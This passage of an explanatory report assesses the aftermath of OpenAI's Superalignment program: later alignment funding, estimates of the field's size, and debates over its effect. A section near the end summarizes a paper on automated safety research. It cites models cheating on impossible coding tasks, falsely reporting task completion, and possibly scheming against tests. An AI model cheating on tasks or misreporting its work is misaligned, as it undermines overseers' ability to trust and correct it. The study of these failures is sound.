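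The value of this research for safety depends on whether a method can carry over to fuzzy work, as Anthropic hopes. The agents' results don't yet support that hope. Performance fell by half from mathematics to coding, and the one trial on a production model failed. No one could calculate a PGR for fuzzy work, because it has no agreed correct answers. For research proposals, the nearest substitute is the opinion of researchers, who agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion.

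## Later safety funding and the dispute over what the push achieved

By early 2026, other funders were spending several times as much on alignment research as OpenAI had offered through its Fast Grants. The biggest new program was the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards in February 2026. By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the total to £27 million, or about $36 million.

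### The new programs

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded roughly 7% of them, whereas OpenAI had funded fewer than 2% of those it received. UK AISI's average award was about £450,000 ($600,000), three times the Fast Grants average.

The institute also took longer to choose, with about seven months between the launch and the awards, compared with roughly four for the Fast Grants. It assessed every application, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Even the 41 shortlisted applicants who were turned down got some advice from people who knew the field. OpenAI could hardly have given such advice to 2,700 applicants in four weeks.

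UK AISI looked well beyond computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the effects of building a system that deliberately forgets things. LawZero, a nonprofit whose founder is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, much like the prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues tested at OpenAI. (Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers.)

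OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total and probably more than it spent of its own money on the Fast Grants. It had chosen the winners of those grants itself and asked mainly for work on its own team's agenda. This time, OpenAI promised in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection and would only let UK AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted. OpenAI argued that outsiders should pursue ideas that might not fit any one company's plans, in case today's dominant methods fail to scale.

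The awards can support people for longer than a Superalignment Fellowship did. The ELLIS Institute, a German research center, received a two-year grant that pays for five full-time researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. But the fund has not been a regular source of money. UK AISI said in February that it would take applications for another round in the summer. The Alignment Project later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

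Eric Schmidt, who had backed the Fast Grants, continued to fund safety research through Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit he and his wife Wendy founded in 2024. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced a program with 27 projects and the same total funding as the Fast Grants. The program focused on ways to test and evaluate language models rather than on controlling future superhuman ones. OpenAI provided access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power. That July, Schmidt Sciences (2025) also joined the Alignment Project.

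Superhuman AI has since become a larger part of the nonprofit's plans. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out three research aims, one of which is overseeing systems when people can't directly evaluate their work. It also lists 20 further projects on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. One of them aims to make that reasoning easier to follow for scalable oversight. In the latest call for proposals, described in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, applicants could ask for either up to $1 million or from $1 million to $5 million and more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences preferred the larger proposals, and a single $5 million grant would equal half the Fast Grants budget.

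FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does and funds safety research, has made the grant closest to OpenAI's original topic. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a project by Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley that uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of AI systems that already play chess or Go better than any person. Burns and his coauthors had used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor. In these games, researchers can study real people and a truly superhuman system, although board games have a definite winner, unlike most work that people will want from AI. FAR.AI's money came from a $12 million grant by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. FAR.AI lacked the staff to review open applications, so it considered only researchers nominated by established experts, whereas an unknown doctoral student had a chance of getting a grant from OpenAI in 2024.

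Some other safety funding went to quite different problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 awards totaling more than $5 million, made through calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

### OpenAI's new fellowship

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is the closest thing to a successor to the Superalignment Fellowship, but it has a different purpose. It lasts just under five months, from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, compared with a year for the 2024 award. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor at OpenAI, and they can work in Berkeley alongside other safety fellows. They must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset.

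OpenAI listed safety evaluation, privacy, severe misuse and "agentic oversight" (the supervision of AI systems that act on their own) among its priorities. It did not mention superintelligence. The Superalignment Fellowship was for graduate students, while the new fellowship is also open to engineers and practitioners, including people from social science and cybersecurity.

Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models through its API but no access to its internal systems, so they can't do some of the research the Superalignment team was known for. Burns and his coauthors trained unreleased base models, and Gao and colleagues examined GPT-4's internal activity. Fellows can do similar experiments only on open models, as many outside researchers already do.

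| Program | Size | Length | Who selects | Support besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | $10 million, 50 awards | One year for fellows | OpenAI | Contact with OpenAI researchers |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, 60 projects | Two years for the ELLIS Institute's award | UK AISI, with expert reviewers | Cloud computing, API credits, expert advice |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for 27 projects in 2025, larger grants in 2026 | One to three years in the 2026 call | Schmidt Sciences | Computing, OpenAI API access |
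| FAR.AI | $12 million | – | FAR.AI, from experts' nominations | – |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | One pilot group | Just under five months | OpenAI | Mentors, computing, API credits |

The newer programs more than replace the Fast Grants for university professors. They help graduate students seeking a year of independent funding much less, because most of the grants go to established researchers, who then decide whom to hire.

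### Few names to compare

If Fast Grants recipients later won money from these programs, that would be direct evidence that they had stayed in the field. Universities have publicly named only three of the professors OpenAI funded: Chien-Ju Ho, Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora. None of them is among the researchers UK AISI and Schmidt Sciences highlighted in their announcements, or among FAR.AI's four listed grantees.

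That is weak evidence that the recipients left. UK AISI highlighted only three of its 60 projects, and Ho, Li and Arora account for few of the 50 Fast Grants awards. Recipients could also have continued with other funding or none.

Several universities did receive both superalignment grants and later safety funding. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton won Schmidt Sciences awards, two Stanford researchers are leading an Alignment Project study, and Tomlin was at Berkeley. Those four universities received 58% of the superalignment grants in OpenAI's tax return. But they have some of the largest AI departments in the United States, so they would probably appear on any two lists of AI grants.

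Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois is the clearest example of a researcher who won safety funding more than once, and he has no known connection to the Fast Grants. He is on a list of academics funded by Open Philanthropy, and *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) reports that he won a Schmidt Sciences award to study whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. His university is not among the recipients listed in OpenAI's tax return, so researchers could evidently win repeated safety funding without OpenAI.

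### Fifty awards in a field of about 600

Any effect the program had on the number of safety researchers was modest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of 604 people working full time in technical AI safety, at 67 organizations, and another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. In 2022, the same author had estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers.

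If each of the 50 Fast Grants awards had turned one newcomer into a full-time safety researcher who was still working in 2025, those 50 people would make up 8% of the technical total. The grants could not have directly achieved much more than that unless professors used the money to recruit several people each. A more cautious guess might count only the 36 or so awards that probably went to individuals. If half of those recipients were new to the field and stayed, they would make up 3% of the total.

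The total is rough. The author estimated each organization's size from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. One reader noticed that estimates for past years had kept rising as the author discovered existing groups that earlier counts had missed, and calculated that the 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% too low. In that case, even 50 recruits would be only 4% to 6% of the field.

The count also leaves out much of the work that OpenAI paid for. It includes EleutherAI, with five people, but not the research groups of Ho, Li or Arora. A theorist who spends a third of the week on weak-to-strong generalization may do useful alignment research without being counted.

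### The argument that OpenAI mobilized researchers

OpenAI itself argued that a bold promise would draw people in. When it announced the grants, it called superintelligence alignment one of the world's most important unsolved technical problems, but said it was "solvable with a concerted effort" and that there was plenty of "low-hanging fruit". It wanted to "rally the best researchers and engineers in the world" and told newcomers there had never been a better time to start.

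The theory was that the program would motivate people to work on alignment. Many capable people avoid a problem that seems hopeless or seems to require years of philosophy first. A company with OpenAI's standing could make the subject respectable, and the weak-to-strong paper gave newcomers an experiment they could run within weeks. On this view, the program could have been worthwhile even if the four-year deadline was never realistic.

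The best evidence for it would be researchers who entered alignment because of the program and stayed after the money ended. A change in what unfunded people worked on would also help, and there is more evidence of that. Yao and colleagues cite about 30 papers that followed the original one, and researchers in several countries joined in with money from their own governments. The 2,700 grant applications, more than four times the number of people counted in the technical field in 2025, also show that OpenAI reached far beyond the existing community.

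Schmidt's later spending fits the argument too. Within two months of OpenAI launching the grants with his support, he had published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* about the difficulty of encoding human values in AI, which Adams quotes. A year later, his nonprofit began its own program. Working with OpenAI may have strengthened his interest, but it is just as possible that he backed the Fast Grants because he was already interested. Neither Schmidt Sciences nor UK AISI credited Superalignment when announcing its program.

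A $150,000 award with a short application form might attract many applicants whatever its purpose. UK AISI's experience partly supports this, since it drew over 800 applications without promising to solve anything in four years, although it mostly heard from research teams, while OpenAI had also invited graduate students. The follow-up papers are harder to explain this way because no OpenAI money was on offer for them. They are good evidence that the push changed what some researchers studied. They are weaker evidence on whether it made anyone an alignment researcher for good, since a theorist can publish one paper on the subject and return to other problems in learning theory.

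### The argument that the promise gave false reassurance

Critics read OpenAI's broken promise as a sign that the company no longer took safety seriously, which they saw as worse than a failed research program. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the most developed version of this argument in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), published five days after Leike explained his resignation. Salib wrote that the Superalignment team "was supposed to be evidence of OpenAI's sober approach" to dangerous technology, and grouped it with other signals of responsibility, such as the nonprofit's control over the company. By May 2024 the team was gone, and most of the board members who had voted to remove Altman had lost their seats.

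Salib considered several innocent explanations for disbanding the team. OpenAI might have solved alignment, or learned that it would never build anything dangerous enough to need it, in which case Leike and Sutskever were defending an obsolete department. Salib found this implausible because both men could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. He also considered that people inside the company might have honestly come to disagree about the danger, but he still thought it "wildly irresponsible" to disband the team ten months after describing the work as a threat to humanity.

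He concluded that OpenAI had either abandoned public safety for profit or never meant what it said about the risks. He thought the first was more likely, because companies don't normally promote a product by telling customers it might kill them.

Leike was at Anthropic before the end of the month, doing much the same research, so he could have left OpenAI simply because a competitor offered better conditions. This weakens Salib's argument that, because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on alignment, anyone who left must have concluded that the company had given up on it. Salib also took the 20% pledge to be for the team alone, the stricter reading of OpenAI's ambiguous wording. Kahn's reporting on the team's rejected requests for chips is stronger evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver.

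Salib did not show that the promise had made anyone less careful while it lasted, which is what false reassurance would require. Good evidence would be a regulator who cited the pledge as a reason to wait, or investors who stopped asking about safety because of it. Another reason to doubt the effect is that OpenAI announced the team with a warning about human extinction. Some readers may have felt reassured, but others must have learned for the first time how serious the company considered the problem. Any reassurance can't have lasted much beyond May 2024, when the team's closure made headlines.

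The Safety Fellowship drew the same suspicion. The Next Web observed that OpenAI announced it within hours of the New Yorker investigation into its safety record, and that it supported outside researchers instead of rebuilding teams inside the company. Farrow also pointed out the timing. OpenAI must have planned the program earlier, since it could not have arranged mentors, office space and an application process in a few hours. But the reporters had already asked to interview its safety researchers, so the company knew an article was coming and could have chosen the date with the article in mind. The Next Web left open whether outside fellows could replace in-house research.

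### When the research itself reassures

Bowkis and colleagues, at the institute that runs the Alignment Project, warn that honest automated research could still produce a misleading safety case. Their concern is technical, and they don't accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

The paper examines a plan, similar to OpenAI's, in which each round of research ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model and use it to help research its successor. An error at one stage can therefore affect every later stage.

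Scientists can usually recover from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Alignment researchers who wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it, when they may no longer be able to correct it.

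AI agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for secret scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper also cites developers' own figures for existing models, which show that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the tasks will become harder to check.

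Salib faults OpenAI for abandoning the effort. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, the team could have produced false confidence even with the missing compute, and perhaps more of it, because thousands of agents would generate more evidence than anyone could read. A developer could test for this by planting known flaws in a large body of automated research and asking people to judge whether the model was safe.

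Defenders of the Superalignment agenda have a good reply in the same paper. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-check research reliably, and name generalization and scalable oversight as the two leading ways to teach this. These were the two main training ideas in OpenAI's July 2023 plan. Bowkis and colleagues think both still face serious open problems, but they offer no third option that they consider more promising.

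### Whether the field would have grown anyway

The remaining possibility is that alignment research would have grown about as much without OpenAI's program. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* makes no claim about Superalignment, but its author's 2022 forecast, made before OpenAI announced the program, is a crude but useful baseline. It predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025. The later count was 604, or 120 more.

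The 2025 count includes organizations that the earlier one missed, some of which already existed in 2022. The difference between the counts is therefore partly growth and partly better counting. The totals don't show how much is due to each, so they can't establish that the push added any of those 120 people.

The data can't show whether growth sped up after 2023 either, because the author assumed for simplicity that every organization had always been its present size. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. If an established laboratory had doubled its safety staff in early 2024 because of OpenAI's example, the graph would include the new people from the year the laboratory opened.

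UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which all date from 2023 and specialize in testing models, account for 100 of the 604 positions. They would be a sixth of the field even if OpenAI had never formed its team. Governments also had their own reasons to act. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the British fund came a week after the White House called for similar spending, and that ministers presented alignment partly as a way to remove a barrier to AI adoption.

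OpenAI's grants added to existing funding for academic alignment research. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had funded many professors, including Dan Klein at Berkeley and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford, to work on making AI truthful and honest. OpenAI did not choose its grant winners until about April.

The argument that the field would have grown in size without OpenAI is fairly convincing, but it is weaker as an explanation of what researchers chose to study. A steady rise in the number of safety researchers would not by itself have produced dozens of papers on one experimental setup, and Leike said he probably wouldn't have thought of that setup without Burns. Someone might have published a similar idea a year or two later, but the existing work clearly grew out of the December 2023 paper.

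The effect of the grants is easier to measure than the effect of the announcement. OpenAI could compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since the two groups should have been about equally able and motivated. Suppose that two years later 60% of the first group were still doing alignment research, against 50% of the second. Across 50 awards, the grants would then have kept about five people in the field, at a cost of $2 million each. If the figures were 60% and 20%, they would have kept 20 people, at $500,000 each.

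OpenAI has the names needed for such a comparison but has not published them. UK AISI could run its own by comparing the 60 teams it funded with the 41 it shortlisted but turned down, although it would have to wait a year or two for results.
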